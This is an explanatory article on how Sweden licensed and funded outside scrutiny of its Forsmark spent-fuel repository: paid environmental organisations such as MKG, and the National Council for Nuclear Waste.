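# Paid critics and an independent council: outside scrutiny of Sweden's nuclear waste repository

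## How Sweden licenses and pays for a spent fuel repository

Sweden plans to bury the spent fuel from its nuclear reactors about 500 metres deep in the bedrock at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast north of Stockholm. The Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB), which is owned by the nuclear power companies, worked on the technology for more than 40 years and began construction in 2025. Two groups outside the industry and the regulator examined its plans. Environmental organisations received money to do so from 2005 to 2023, and the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste (the Council), a committee of scholars, advised the government from 1992 to 2022. Their record is evidence about what a society gains by paying outsiders to criticise a safety argument that nobody can fully test, a question that also arises in the governance of artificial intelligence.

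The spent fuel comes mainly from 12 reactors, six of them now permanently shut, according to *Sweden’s Eighth National Report under the Joint Convention* (2024) by Regeringskansliet (the Swedish Government Offices). It spends at least nine months in pools at the power plant. A ship then takes it to Clab, the central interim store near Oskarshamn, where it stays under water for at least 30 years. The repository must hold about 12,000 tonnes of fuel in 6,000 canisters, and its tunnels will eventually total more than 60 kilometres, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Construction of Sweden’s used fuel repository begins*.

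### KBS-3 and its barriers

SKB's method is called KBS-3 after the third version of the design, from 1983, according to *Endlagersuche in Skandinavien* in the German daily taz. At an encapsulation plant beside Clab, SKB will seal the fuel into canisters about five metres long. Each canister has a ductile iron insert for mechanical strength and a copper shell, five centimetres thick, to resist corrosion. At Forsmark, SKB will place the canisters one by one in vertical holes in the rock and pack them in bentonite, a clay that takes up groundwater and swells until it fills the gaps. The bentonite cushions the canister against movements of the rock and keeps water away from the copper, and if a canister leaks, it should hold back what comes out. The bedrock, the last barrier, keeps the fuel away from people and gives the clay and metal stable surroundings for a very long time.

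The copper is the most important of these barriers. While it stays whole, groundwater cannot reach the fuel and nothing radioactive can leave. Much of what the clay and rock do is protect the copper, and they become the main defence only after a canister has failed. All 6,000 canisters have the same copper shell, so a mistake about how copper behaves underground would affect every one of them. Doubts about KBS-3 have therefore centred on the copper. SKB expects it to last, but taz reported that some corrosion specialists fear leaks after as little as 100 years.

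Regulators dispute the idea that a repository's safety depends on one metal. *Finnland* (2026), by Deutschlandfunk, reports that the repository Finland has built at Olkiluoto, which uses the same combination of iron, copper and bentonite, received its operating licence in October 2026. *O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume* (2026), by the Romanian agency Mediafax, relays a statement by Jaakko Leino, a director at the Finnish radiation safety authority, that the repository's safety rests on canister, clay and rock together and not on any single structure or material. That is a fair description of the design, but how much protection would remain if many canisters failed early has to be calculated.

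### What the safety case claims

A safety case is the documented argument, with its evidence, that a facility will be safe. For a power plant, it covers some decades of operation, during which staff on site can notice and repair faults. The post-closure part of a repository's safety case cannot rely on staff to do this, because it covers a period on the order of 100,000 years after SKB has filled and sealed the tunnels.

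The argument starts with the site and the condition of the barriers on the day of closure. It then covers how the repository and its surroundings might change, and includes an estimate of how well the barriers would prevent or slow the release of radioactive substances. The regulator, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten, SSM), organised its review in much the same way. In slides shown to the court examining the case, SSM listed its areas of focus as SKB's site investigation and modelling, the initial state of the facility and long-term radiation safety (Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten, 2017).

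No experiment can run for the 100,000 years that the argument covers. SKB's underground laboratory at Äspö, near Oskarshamn, opened in 1995 and is now preparing to close after three decades, or 0.03 per cent of that period. In one series of trials there, known as LOT, SKB left packages of bentonite and copper in the rock for years, then dug them up to see how they had changed. Tests with real spent fuel tend to be even shorter. According to the Research Support Office's *Research visits*, British researchers have started year-long experiments, approximately, at Studsvik, a Swedish nuclear research site, to learn how British fuel behaves in groundwater. They are planning for disposal that lasts tens to hundreds of thousands of years.

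So SKB has to extrapolate. It measures a process over years, explains it with chemistry or mechanics, and uses a model to project the result forward. The main weakness of this method is that the model may omit a process or get it wrong. A reaction too slow to detect in a ten-year test can still matter over ten thousand years, and two competent scientists can disagree about what the same corroded sample implies. Outside criticism could matter because no final test will settle the question, so confidence in the safety case depends on how hard people have tried to find errors in it.

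The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) did not require strict proof from SKB. Regeringskansliet wrote that, at the licensing stage, SSM judged whether SKB had made a credible case that its plans were feasible, and whether the facilities could be expected to meet the radiation safety rules once SKB had worked out the detailed design and built them. In *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel*, SSM wrote that SKB had "the potential to meet" the requirements. SKB has continued to update the safety case since then. It published a new main report, *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark*, in 2022 and revised it in December 2025.

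### Who applies and who decides

SKB, the applicant, belongs to Vattenfall (36 per cent), Forsmarks Kraftgrupp (30), OKG (22) and Sydkraft Nuclear Power (12), according to Nuclear Engineering International. The law makes the companies that produced the waste responsible for disposing of it. Starting long before any application, they must also submit a research, development and demonstration (RD&D) programme every three years. SSM reviews it and invites public comments, so critics could regularly object while the design was still open.

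A repository needs approval under two laws, and the two cases run side by side. Under the Act on Nuclear Activities, SSM reviews the application against its own safety regulations, consults municipalities, universities, environmental organisations and others, and sends the file to the government with an opinion. SSM described this role in *Sammanfattande rapport över SSM:s granskning av SKB:s ansökningar enligt kärntekniklagen* (2018), its summary of the review. Under the Environmental Code, the Land and Environment Court at Nacka, outside Stockholm, examines the same project. The Code's principles include precaution, the best available technology and the most suitable site, and it requires the applicant to consult the public and assess the environmental impact. The Court first advises the government on whether the project is permissible. If the government decides that it is, the case returns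 to the Court, which issues the permit and sets conditions.

SSM's examination overlaps with the Court's. SSM is a consultative body to the Court, and its specialists took part in the Court's hearing. The Court can still weigh the evidence differently, and it did in January 2018, when it asked for more documentation on the copper canister on the same day that SSM endorsed the application.

The host municipality, Östhammar for the repository and Oskarshamn for the encapsulation plant, has a veto, which it must use before the government decides. The veto is a strong power, but it does not give the municipality the means to test the science itself. In the papers for an October 2020 council meeting (Östhammars kommun, *Kallelse och ärendelista*, 2020), Östhammar wrote that long-term safety had been reliably investigated and that it relied on SSM's expertise and judgement. It had also wanted clarity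 about who would be responsible for the repository in the far future, and it considered that settled when parliament clarified the state's responsibility in June 2020. Östhammar thus largely adopted SSM's judgement on the science, so a second technical opinion had to come from elsewhere.

The government grants or refuses the licence under the Act on Nuclear Activities. Under the Environmental Code, it decides only whether the project is permissible, and the Court issues the permit. The government treats the two cases as separate matters, as it noted in its licence decision, *Ansökan om tillstånd enligt lagen (1984:3) om kärnteknisk verksamhet*. Before deciding, it can ask for supplements or further consultation, and it asked for both with SKB's application.

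### Approval in steps

A government licence does not by itself allow SKB to dig. The licence of January 2022 came with the condition that SSM continue to review the project stage by stage, and at each stage SKB has to submit a safety report with more detail than the one before:

- With the application, SKB files a first preliminary report, which SSM reviews for its opinion to the government.
- Before construction of the facility, SSM must approve a preliminary safety analysis report, known as the PSAR.
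- Before trial operation, SSM must approve a renewed safety analysis report that describes the facility as built.
- Before routine operation, SSM must approve a further version.
- Before final closure, SSM must approve a last report, and the government then decides whether SKB may seal the repository.

SSM can reject SKB's safety reports or approve them with conditions. In May 2022 it refused to approve the preliminary safety report for storing more fuel at Clab (*Prövning av preliminär säkerhetsredovisning för utökad mellanlagring i Clab*, 2022). SKB could go ahead only after SSM approved an updated report in February 2024. In November 2024 SSM approved, with conditions, the preliminary safety report for extending SFR, the existing repository for short-lived waste at Forsmark (*Godkännande av SKB:s preliminära säkerhetsredovisning och beslut om ytterligare villkor*, 2024). Before SKB builds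 the most demanding of the new rock vaults there, it must submit a detailed account of the construction for separate approval.

Stepwise review suits a project that will take most of a century, because SKB can learn some things about the rock only by digging. The drawback is that part of the evidence arrives after the political decision, when the municipality no longer has a veto. It therefore mattered a great deal to critics whether they would still have money, and someone obliged to listen to them, during the later steps.

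### The Nuclear Waste Fund

Sweden makes the nuclear companies pay for their waste in advance. According to the Nuclear Waste Fund's *History*, reactor owners have paid fees into the fund since 1982, and a few other licence holders have done so since 2010. A government authority, also called the Nuclear Waste Fund, manages the money. SKB estimates the total cost, the National Debt Office reviews that estimate and proposes fees, and the government sets them, usually for three years at a time.

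The fees for 2025 were 5.6 öre (hundredths of a krona) per kilowatt-hour for Forsmark, 8.4 for Oskarshamn and 10.0 for Ringhals, according to the Swedish National Debt Office's *How is nuclear waste management to be financed?*. Barsebäck, which no longer produces electricity, paid SEK 370 million a year instead. The reactor owners must also pledge guarantees in case a plant closes early or costs are higher than expected.

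The Nuclear Waste Fund held SEK 82.9 billion at the end of 2024. The Fund only manages the money and pays it out. Since 2018, the National Debt Office has decided on most payments, though the government decides in some cases. The law limits what the money may cover. It is mainly for the companies' own costs of handling and disposing of the waste and dismantling the reactors, including the research this requires. It may also pay for some oversight of the companies, including supervision by public authorities and support for municipalities.

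Only a small share of the Fund's payments goes to scrutiny. Of the SEK 4.1 billion the Fund paid out in 2024, SKB received about 1.86 billion and most of the remainder went to other nuclear companies. Östhammar received 3.0 million and Oskarshamn 1.6 million, together about 0.1 per cent of the total. Environmental organisations are not listed among the recipients for 2023 to 2025, though they received money from the Fund under separate rules until January 2017.

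Each company's fees may cover only its own costs and its share of the joint costs. Any money left after that goes back to the company. The industry therefore pays for any scrutiny the Fund finances, but has no say in who receives the money. This separation made the Fund an attractive source of money for paying critics.

### From application to construction

Dates up to 2022 come from the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority and Regeringskansliet. Later dates come from *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan* (2026), a progress report by the host municipality, Östhammars kommun.

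- **16 March 2011:** SKB applies under both laws.
- **Autumn 2017:** The Land and Environment Court holds its main hearing.
- **23 January 2018:** SSM and the Court give the government their opinions.
- **Spring 2019:** SKB submits the supplement that the government has invited.
- **27 January 2022:** The government grants the licence under the Act on Nuclear Activities and declares the project permissible under the Environmental Code.
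- **24 October 2024:** The Court issues the environmental permit and lets SKB begin some work even if opponents appeal.
- **January 2025:** SKB breaks ground on the 15th, and in the same month asks SSM to approve the PSAR.
- **October 2025:** After an appeal, the Supreme Court lets the permit stand.
- **February 2026:** SSM circulates draft conditions, mainly on how SKB is to investigate the rock and adapt the repository to it.
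- **October 2026:** Construction continues. Members of a British government committee who had visited Forsmark in September described it as under way since 2025, in a note that appears in nuclear-news' *UK’s Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) visit to Sweden’s radioactive waste* (2026).

The construction work that the municipality described in April 2026 was all above ground: clearing forest, preparing a site for excavated rock, and building a water treatment plant and a bridge for the canisters. SKB may not start work on the rock until SSM has approved the PSAR, and on 28 April the municipality still listed that approval as outstanding, although taz wrote that month of work on a huge tunnel system. The British visitors reported no decision on the PSAR either. SKB planned about two years of surface work from early 2025. It expects the repository to be ready for its first canisters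 in the 2030s and to reach its full extent in the 2080s, according to SKB's *Construction begins on Swedish Spent Fuel Repository*.

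## How environmental organisations were paid

In 2004 Sweden changed its law on the financing of nuclear waste so that the Nuclear Waste Fund could support environmental organisations that took part in planning the repository. The change was a trial, and organisations could draw on the money from 2005. SKB was then consulting the public about its environmental impact statement, which describes how a project will affect people and nature. According to a memorandum from the environment ministry (Miljödepartementet), *Långsiktig finansiering av kommuners och ideella föreningars medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (2022), the government argued in its bill (2003/04:116) that organisations able to ask informed questions would raise the quality of the studies SKB had to present. It said they should also be able to hire the experts they needed and trusted. The government held that decisions about the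 spent fuel had to have firm support among everyone with a stake in them, and thought it would be unfortunate if a lack of money kept national organisations out.

Two Swedish regulators were already reviewing SKB's research, but critics could now choose their own specialists. Consultation also gave them some legal leverage, because the Land and Environment Court can dismiss an application if the consultation or the impact statement is inadequate.

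Under the Environmental Code, an applicant and the associations that appeal against a decision do not have to pay each other's legal costs. Industry money for critics could look like a breach of that rule. The government answered that the rule applied to the permit proceedings, not to the earlier work on the impact statement. The applicant had to pay for that work anyway, and the government saw no objection in principle to making it pay for other people's part in it too. The distinction between preparing a case and arguing it in court mattered again when the government had to decide how long the support could last.

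### Fourteen years of requests

Finansieringsutredningen (2003), the government inquiry that proposed the trial, traced the requests for funding to a "Dialogue Project" started in 1990 by the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI), one of the two agencies that later merged into SSM. The project examined how the licensing of a repository could earn public trust. Public agencies, the association of municipalities and several environmental organisations took part, but SKB declined. In 1993 the participants recommended that municipalities, environmental organisations and people living nearby should get enough money to take a serious part, for instance with the help of their own experts.

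Municipalities got money first, under a law that from 1996 let them use the Fund to inform their residents about nuclear waste. The government had written that it did not intend organisations to benefit, but municipalities began passing small sums to local groups, and the authorities accepted this. National organisations could not get money this way. In 1998 an association called Avfallskedjan ("the waste chain") asked for SEK 3.7 million over three years, partly so that critical local groups could get their own expert help. The government refused, and Anna Lindh, then environment minister, explained that it had no means of granting money for that purpose. Two years later the People's Campaign against Nuclear Power and Nuclear Weapons and Friends of the Earth Sweden asked for SEK 2.3 million a year until Sweden had chosen a method and a site. By October 2003 they had not received an answer.

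The two regulators and the Council sided with the organisations, at least to the extent of urging the government to consider the matter. The Council left it to politicians to decide whether national environmental organisations were representative enough to deserve the support.

### The case against

Finansieringsutredningen had until August 2004 to report on the whole financing system, but in late November 2003 the government told it to deliver its proposal on the organisations by 17 December. The proposal is short and unusually frank about the objections to paying them. The state did not pay organisations to take part in other large projects, and those organisations could cite this case as a precedent. It might be enough that SKB already had a duty to investigate and the regulators already checked its work. It could be hard to decide who should qualify. Organisations might also use the money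 to obstruct a solution instead of improving it.

That last worry had some substance. An unsolved waste problem is one of the better arguments against running the reactors, so someone who wants to close them can gain from it. Finansieringsutredningen wrote that it wanted the organisations to take part constructively, but it proposed no test of whether they did, and the later rules contain none. Those rules limited what the money could pay for but set no conditions on the organisations' opinions.

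The inquiry concluded that nuclear waste was special enough to justify an experiment, though it did not rebut the objections one by one. Its reasons were that the project was extremely long-term, that many people thought it particularly dangerous, and that the way decisions were reached was in dispute. These reasons answer the worry about precedent reasonably well, but they do less to show that SKB and the regulators would miss something without paid critics. Here the inquiry assumed that the organisations had knowledgeable and committed members whose views would improve the result and increase public confidence in whatever solution Sweden chose. This was plausible, but nobody could yet check it against experience in Sweden, which was a good reason to run a trial and evaluate it at the end.

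Four of the inquiry's experts attached a joint statement with sections on the roles set by law and the consequences for business.

### The rules

To decide how much to offer, the inquiry started from what a municipality could get, which was then up to SEK 4 million a year. It proposed SEK 3 million a year for all the organisations together. The Fund had paid out about SEK 964 million in 2002, so the support would have been about 0.3 per cent of its spending. The ceiling later rose slightly, and the membership requirement fell:

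| | Proposal of 2003 | Later rules |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of members | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Most that one organisation could get in a year | SEK 2.5 million | SEK 2.5 million |
| Most for all organisations in a year | SEK 3 million | SEK 3.5 million |
| End of support | After a four-year trial | 12 months after the announcement of SKB's application |

A coalition could count the members of its associations toward the minimum membership, as long as it counted each person only once. An organisation's members had to elect its board. It had to hold an annual meeting open to them, and that meeting had to adopt statutes on how the organisation made decisions and chose its auditors. Its main income could not come from business, and it had to be using its right to take part in the consultation.

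The inquiry took its figure of 2,000 members from the Environmental Code, which then required that many for an association to appeal against environmental decisions. The Code's minimum later fell to 100, but the minimum for financial support stayed at 1,000. By 2022, an association with 300 members could therefore challenge a permit in court but was too small to receive money for studying the application.

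Organisations applied by 30 September for the following calendar year and received the money in advance, so a small office could hire staff without first building up reserves. If applications exceeded the annual limit, the authority in charge had to spread the money geographically and consider each organisation's membership, needs and earlier support.

Organisations could spend the money on salaries, premises and other administrative costs. They could use it to take part in the consultation and to comment on the application and impact statement. They could also use it to "follow and assess" questions about the disposal of spent fuel and its effects on health or the environment. This last use was the broadest, and the most useful to an office that wanted to build up knowledge between consultation meetings. The inquiry's proposal had expressly included investigations that would help an organisation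 ask informed questions.

The rules excluded information aimed directly at the general public from support unless it concerned the consultation. This was their main protection against the Fund paying for a campaign, but the distinction was not very clear in practice. The main recipient ran a website and a newsletter on nuclear waste throughout these years, and almost all its income came from the support.

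SKB's application was announced on 29 January 2016, almost five years after SKB filed it. The 12 months ran out in January 2017, before the Court's main hearing.

### MKG, Milkas and Oss

Some of the organisations had told the inquiry in October 2003 that they might set up a joint secretariat. Two coalitions eventually received support. The larger was the Swedish NGO Office for Nuclear Waste Review (Miljöorganisationernas kärnavfallsgranskning, MKG), founded in 2004. The other was Milkas, the environmental movement's nuclear waste secretariat, which grew out of the movement against nuclear power.

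In 2008 MKG's members were the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, two of its county branches, the youth organisation Fältbiologerna (the Field Biologists) and a local group from Östhammar called Oss, according to MKG (2008), a comment on SKB's research programme. The Society alone had 178,000 members, so MKG easily met the membership requirement. By 2022 Friends of the Earth Sweden and a third county branch belonged to MKG, and Oss was no longer on the ministry's list of members. Milkas then consisted of the People's Campaign against Nuclear Power and Nuclear Weapons and Sero, a national federation of energy associations.

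The ceilings limited MKG to SEK 2.5 million of the 3.5 million, which left at least SEK 1 million for others. When the state budget replaced the Fund, organisations could share up to SEK 2.5 million in 2017 and SEK 3 million a year from 2018. These amounts are small for the work involved. Even at SEK 3.5 million a year, support for the 12 years from 2005 to 2016 would total SEK 42 million, while Miljödepartementet put the cost of the whole disposal project at about SEK 150 billion.

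MKG's share of the money paid for an office with two employees. They took part in the consultations and permit cases, commented on SKB's research programme and on the financing of nuclear waste, followed research, and kept a public archive of documents on their website. A fuller account appears in *Yttrande från Naturskyddsföreningen, Jordens Vänner och Miljöorganisationernas kärnavfallsgranskning (MKG) över Miljödepartementets promemoria* (2022), the joint response of MKG and two of its members to the ministry's memorandum. The account is favourable, as the organisations were describing their own work and wanted the state to keep funding it. But it says openly that MKG depended on public money, and the ministry's figures agree that from 2005 nearly all of MKG's income came from the Fund or, later, the state budget. The small remainder included some EU money.

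From 2004, Oss, whose full name means "opinion group for safe final disposal", instead received support through Östhammar municipality, which could draw on the Fund to inform the public. Oss usually applied for between SEK 200,000 and 450,000, and only once for more than 500,000. Because the money was meant for information, Oss spent most of it on that, including the pay of an information officer. The Fund thus paid Oss mainly to address the general public, which it did not pay MKG to do. MKG's money was for questioning SKB. The difference came from the wording of two provisions, and nobody seems to have planned it.

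The arrangement for Oss also relied more on practice than on law. After the National Debt Office took over the payments in 2018, it found no legal basis for passing the Fund's money to organisations through a municipality. The government agreed in July 2021, and Oss lost its funding.

### Should the industry or the taxpayer pay?

In 2006 Sweden replaced its law on nuclear waste financing, and the government's draft kept the trial unchanged. The government sent the draft to the Council on Legislation (Lagrådet), a body of senior judges that examines bills before parliament votes on them. Lagrådet, which the government had not consulted about the support in 2004, recommended removing the provision.

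It gave two reasons. It doubted that support for associations was compatible with the law's stated purpose, which was to pay for handling the waste and dismantling the reactors. It also argued that associations normally get their support from taxes, not from fees meant to cover specific costs of an industrial or commercial activity. Neither reason concerned whether the associations' criticism was useful.

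The government replied that it was only continuing an existing trial, which should be completed and then evaluated. It defended the principle by citing the Act on Nuclear Activities, which requires reactor owners to carry out all-round research and development on the disposal of their waste. It argued that this duty included ensuring an all-round examination of the questions about disposal, so the cost of outside scrutiny was part of the cost of disposing of the waste.

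This reading stretches the word "all-round", because a company can research a problem from every angle without paying anyone to attack its conclusions. Lagrådet was also right about normal practice, since the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency gives tax money to environmental organisations every year, about SEK 35 million around 2020. The government's better argument is the principle behind the whole Fund, that the producer of the waste pays. On that principle, if the safety case needs determined critics, the producer should pay for them just as it should pay for the regulator, some of whose costs the Fund already covered. Miljödepartementet still defended the government's position in 2022, adding that all-round scrutiny served the purpose of the financing system because it reduced the risk that the state would have to bear the industry's costs.

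The choice mattered to the organisations because a state grant, unlike fees on nuclear operators, competes with schools and defence for money, and the government has to put it in the budget again each year. The environmental agency's grants vary from year to year, both in size and in who receives them.

### The evaluation of 2008

The inquiry had wanted an evaluation after three years to determine whether the organisations had used the money as intended, whether the money had achieved its intended effect, and whether the support should continue. The government gave the task to the Swedish Agency for Public Management (Statskontoret), which reported in 2008.

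According to Miljödepartementet, Statskontoret could not fully establish how the money was used, because the follow-up records did not always show what it had been spent on. But Statskontoret found that the support had helped the organisations take an active part in the consultations, which had led to a more rounded examination of the issues and better consultations. It recommended that the support continue.

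Statskontoret's verdict was favourable, but it could judge only the consultations. SKB did not apply until 2011, so in 2008 it was too early to tell whether paid criticism would make any difference to the safety case. The organisations had also followed SKB's work and taken part in consultations since the 1990s, before the Fund paid them, so the money can at most explain how much they took part and how well. If the accounts do not show in full what the money bought, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from it.

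Statskontoret also noticed that the organisations could use the money more freely than the bill or the parliamentary committee had described. Both had referred to taking part in the consultation. The government's ordinance let organisations follow and assess questions about spent fuel in general, and its wording was not changed.

Statskontoret also suggested the 12-month limit, under which support would end a year after the organisations were invited to comment on the application. This would give them time to write thorough comments and wind up any work that depended on the money. Statskontoret saw no need to pay them while they waited for their turn at the Court's main hearing.

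This was the weakest of its recommendations, because critics need to be well prepared for a hearing, where they can put their objections to SKB in front of judges. Under the limit, MKG would have lost its main income several months before the 2017 hearing if the government had not found money in the state budget. When the government reviewed the rules in 2016, it considered letting the Fund pay until the government had decided on the repository. It concluded that this could amount to paying one side's legal costs, which brought back the distinction it had drawn in 2004.

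### Who could put pressure on the critics?

An organisation that depends on public money has a reason not to displease its funder, but several features of the scheme reduced this pressure. As with the Fund's other payments, the industry could not choose the recipients. Organisations had to meet conditions on size, internal democracy and participation, but did not have to hold any particular view of nuclear power or KBS-3. MKG and Milkas chose their own boards and staff. Auditors checked how they had spent the money, not what they had concluded. MKG later challenged SKB on copper corrosion and continued to receive support.

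The weak point was the choice of administrator. SKI told the inquiry in 2003 that it did not want the job because, as a safety authority, it should not be expected to put safety work aside to handle grants. A better reason to hesitate was that the regulator reviewed SKB's safety case, and the organisations were there to find anything that SKB or the regulator missed. According to Naturskyddsföreningen, Jordens Vänner och MKG, SSM nevertheless distributed MKG's money and checked its use throughout, under both the Fund and the state grant.

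Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten (SSM), the regulator, set out the terms of the state grant in *Information om statligt stöd för arbete med använt kärnbränsle och annat radioaktivt* (2020). Applicants had to submit a plan with a budget for each activity, give details of the larger items, especially those above SEK 200,000, and state what any consultants would examine. An auditor then had to certify that the organisation had used the money as intended. These are ordinary precautions with public money, but they also meant that SSM could learn in advance which parts of the case its critics planned to pay someone to study. SSM published the terms for 2021 funding on 22 December 2020, with a deadline of 22 January 2021, so an office with two salaries to pay began the year without knowing what it would receive.

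There is no sign in MKG's own account that SSM used this position to discourage criticism. If anything, SSM read the law generously. The law allowed the Fund to support work connected with the siting of facilities for spent fuel, and MKG and its members wrote that a strict reading would have limited MKG's work considerably. But a different official or authority could read the law more strictly, as the National Debt Office did from 2018. Östhammar then found that it could no longer charge the Fund for reviewing SKB's research programme. In 2019 the municipality did not comment on the programme, and gave the refusal of funding as its reason.

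### Where the rules steered the work

The rules influenced which subjects the critics examined more than what they said about them. Until 2017 the Fund supported only work on spent fuel. MKG had to rely on its small other income to examine other waste, such as the short-lived waste at SFR or the debris from dismantled reactors. It could use Fund money for international work only if the work directly concerned spent fuel in Sweden. MKG kept separate accounts for two projects that the Fund did not pay for, one on other nuclear waste and one on international work. Both were very small compared with the rest of its budget.

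The restriction followed from the original argument for funding the organisations, which was that spent fuel was unique and so justified an exception. Other waste did not qualify. The ministry repeated this reasoning in 2022, when it warned that wider support would dilute the Fund's purpose. But SKB was planning to extend SFR during the same years, and that project also had a safety case. MKG put more effort into the extension once the state grant covered all radioactive waste, but by then the consultation was nearly over.

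Naturskyddsföreningen, Jordens Vänner and MKG explained that nuclear waste had never ranked high among the concerns of large environmental organisations, whose members cared more about other issues. They expected this to continue and considered it a main reason why the state had decided to offer the money. They called MKG's operation a delicate structure that could quickly disappear without funding. This is a strong argument for earmarked support, without which the environmental movement would probably have had no permanent office reading SKB's reports. It also weakens the claim that MKG spoke for the hundreds of thousands of people behind its member organisations, most of whom had joined for other reasons. The Council had raised the question of representativeness in 1999, and the membership rule settled it only formally. MKG's value to the review depended mainly on whether its two employees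 and the specialists they consulted could find real weaknesses in SKB's case.

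## What the National Council for Nuclear Waste did

The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste, the government's own committee of scholars, also read SKB's reports as an outsider, as MKG's two employees did. Its origins predated the support for environmental organisations. The Council could not grant, refuse or delay a licence, so its influence depended on whether the government, SKB and the regulators chose to listen to it.

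### From KASAM to the Council

In the early 1980s SKB sent drilling teams to possible repository sites without first telling residents. Local protest groups formed a national network and brought in university geologists, who questioned the repository's design. Birgitta Dahl, who became energy minister after the 1982 election, concluded that the organisations responsible for the waste took too narrow an engineering view. In 1985 she set up a consultative board known as KASAM to bring in wider perspectives, inform the public and give the parties a place to talk. Its first chair, Camilla Odhnoff, had been a plant physiologist, a cabinet minister and a county governor. The board included geologists, chemists and a theologian, Anne-Marie Thunberg, who raised the ethical questions.

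At first KASAM had no permanent secretariat and belonged administratively to the National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel, one of three agencies then dealing with nuclear waste. In 1992 the government abolished that agency and moved its work to the inspectorate SKI, but attached KASAM directly to the environment ministry to make it more independent, according to the terms of reference reprinted in the committee's *Nuclear Waste State-of-the-Art Report 2017* (2017). This made the committee independent of the agencies whose reviews it might want to criticise, but more dependent on the government. It took its present English name, the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste, in 2007.

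The government rewrote the Council's task twice. In 1992 it asked for a report on the state of knowledge every three years, a review of each RD&D programme, and advice to the two regulators on request. The Swedish Government's *Supplementary terms of reference for the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste* (2009) made the report annual and required the Council to assess SKB's applications as well. The government also named audiences besides itself: authorities, industry, municipalities, interested organisations, politicians and the media. The Swedish Government's *Supplementary terms of reference for the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste* (2018) made the report due every second year.

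The 2018 terms also changed when the Council's work would end. Under the earlier terms, it would have ended with the government's licence decision on the repository, which came in January 2022. The new terms set an end date of 31 December 2022 and allowed extensions of up to five years at a time. The Council could now follow the project into construction, but only if the government extended its term.

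### Members, staff and money

The government appointed a chair and up to ten other members for fixed terms. Together they had to cover natural science, technology, social science and the humanities. In 2017 the Council had its full eleven members, whose fields included nuclear physics, radiation biology, geology, inorganic chemistry, economic history and the history of ideas. The chair, Carl Reinhold Bråkenhielm, was a professor of the philosophy of life. A Finnish professor of mechanical engineering and a former chief lawyer at SKI assisted the members as outside experts. By then the Council also had its own three-person secretariat.

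Most members were academics, but the chair was not always one. In slides from March 2008, the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste (2008) listed its chair as Torsten Carlsson, a former head of the municipal executive board in Oskarshamn. Oskarshamn was then one of two municipalities competing to host the repository, and the Council was planning a hearing on site selection for that June. Carlsson's knowledge of the subject from a host community's perspective was useful, but a body that presented itself as independent would have been better off with a chair from elsewhere.

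Members could stay for a long time, since the terms of reference set no limit on how often the government could reappoint them. Tuija Hilding-Rydevik, a specialist in environmental assessment, joined in 2002 and was deputy chair in 2022. Bråkenhielm was already vice chair in 2008. Long service is useful on a project where the same questions come up every three years, but it can also make a committee comfortable with the people it reviews.

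In 1992 the government charged the Council's costs to the state budget, under the heading for government commissions. It is unclear whether the Nuclear Waste Fund later reimbursed any of them, because its *Annual Report 2020* gives only the total it paid to state authorities that year, SEK 71 million. Either way, neither SKB nor SSM controlled the Council's money. The 1992 terms did limit the Council's spending, allowing it to travel, hold seminars and hire outsiders only where this was "economically feasible".

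### Reports, reviews and opinions

The Council's most visible product was its state-of-the-art report, which surveyed knowledge about nuclear waste and gave the Council's own assessment. All members and experts endorsed the 2017 and 2022 editions, so ministers did not have to choose between conflicting expert opinions. The need for agreement may have made the report more cautious, because a lone dissenter could not easily use it to press a point.

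The subjects went well beyond SKB's safety case. The 2017 edition covered the history of the law, parliamentary debates, new kinds of reactor and events that might stop the project halfway. Clas-Otto Wene, a former member, contributed a chapter on the organisation that would build the repository. One part of the organisation would build and run the facility for about a century, and another would be responsible for safety over at least 100,000 years. Wene wanted studies of how the two might conflict and of where the safety assessors should sit in the organisation, a question that bears directly on the safety case.

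Other chapters were less relevant to the decisions at hand. The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste's *Nuclear Waste State of the Art Report 2022* (2022) includes three chapters on canister materials and one on a puzzle associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit. Our choices affect who will be born, so it is hard to say that a leaking repository makes someone in the distant future worse off if that person would not otherwise have existed. The Council tried to answer this objection. A regulator would probably not have commissioned such a chapter, and it is hard to see what SKB could have changed in response.

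The Council's reviews of SKB's RD&D programme had a more direct use than most of its reports, because they arrived when the government had to decide on the programme. The Council had to deliver its review within nine months of receiving the programme. SKB submitted one in the autumn of 2016, and the review was due by June 2017. The government could then attach conditions to its decision.

The Council also gave opinions on other people's proposals. In August 2020 the Council (Kärnavfallsrådet, 2020) told the National Debt Office that it agreed the Nuclear Waste Fund was probably underfunded, and that unplanned costs could arise which the companies' guarantees did not cover. Four years earlier, in one of several opinions on the licence application, it had sent the Land and Environment Court a list of questions that SKB had not answered satisfactorily.

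The council published newsletters, met the parties and studied other countries. In 2016 it held six meetings of its own, a seminar on the ethics of the nuclear fuel cycle and another seminar at Almedalen, the annual gathering of Swedish politicians and lobbyists. It talked with the municipalities of Östhammar and Oskarshamn about how to preserve information about the waste for future generations, and travelled to Switzerland to compare how the two countries consulted the public about a repository.

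### From recommendation to decision: the iron insert

The canister's cast iron insert has to withstand the surrounding pressure without cracking, but the copper shell has received most of the attention. Trace elements and radiation can make iron brittle, and a constant load can slowly deform it, a process called creep. In the years before the licence decision, the Council repeatedly pointed out that SKB had started research on the insert late and that significant uncertainties remained. It wanted to know how embrittlement and creep would act together.

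In response to this concern, the Council proposed that the government use the licence to require SKB to continue research on the barriers until final closure and report the results in its RD&D programmes. It also wanted new experiments on copper corrosion and the iron insert under repository conditions, for example in a demonstration facility beside the repository.

The government agreed with much of the Council's reasoning. When it declared the project permissible in January 2022, it referred to the Council's view and wrote that research on the insert and the copper had to continue. But it did not write this requirement into the licence, because it considered the RD&D programme and the stepwise review enough to ensure that the research would happen.

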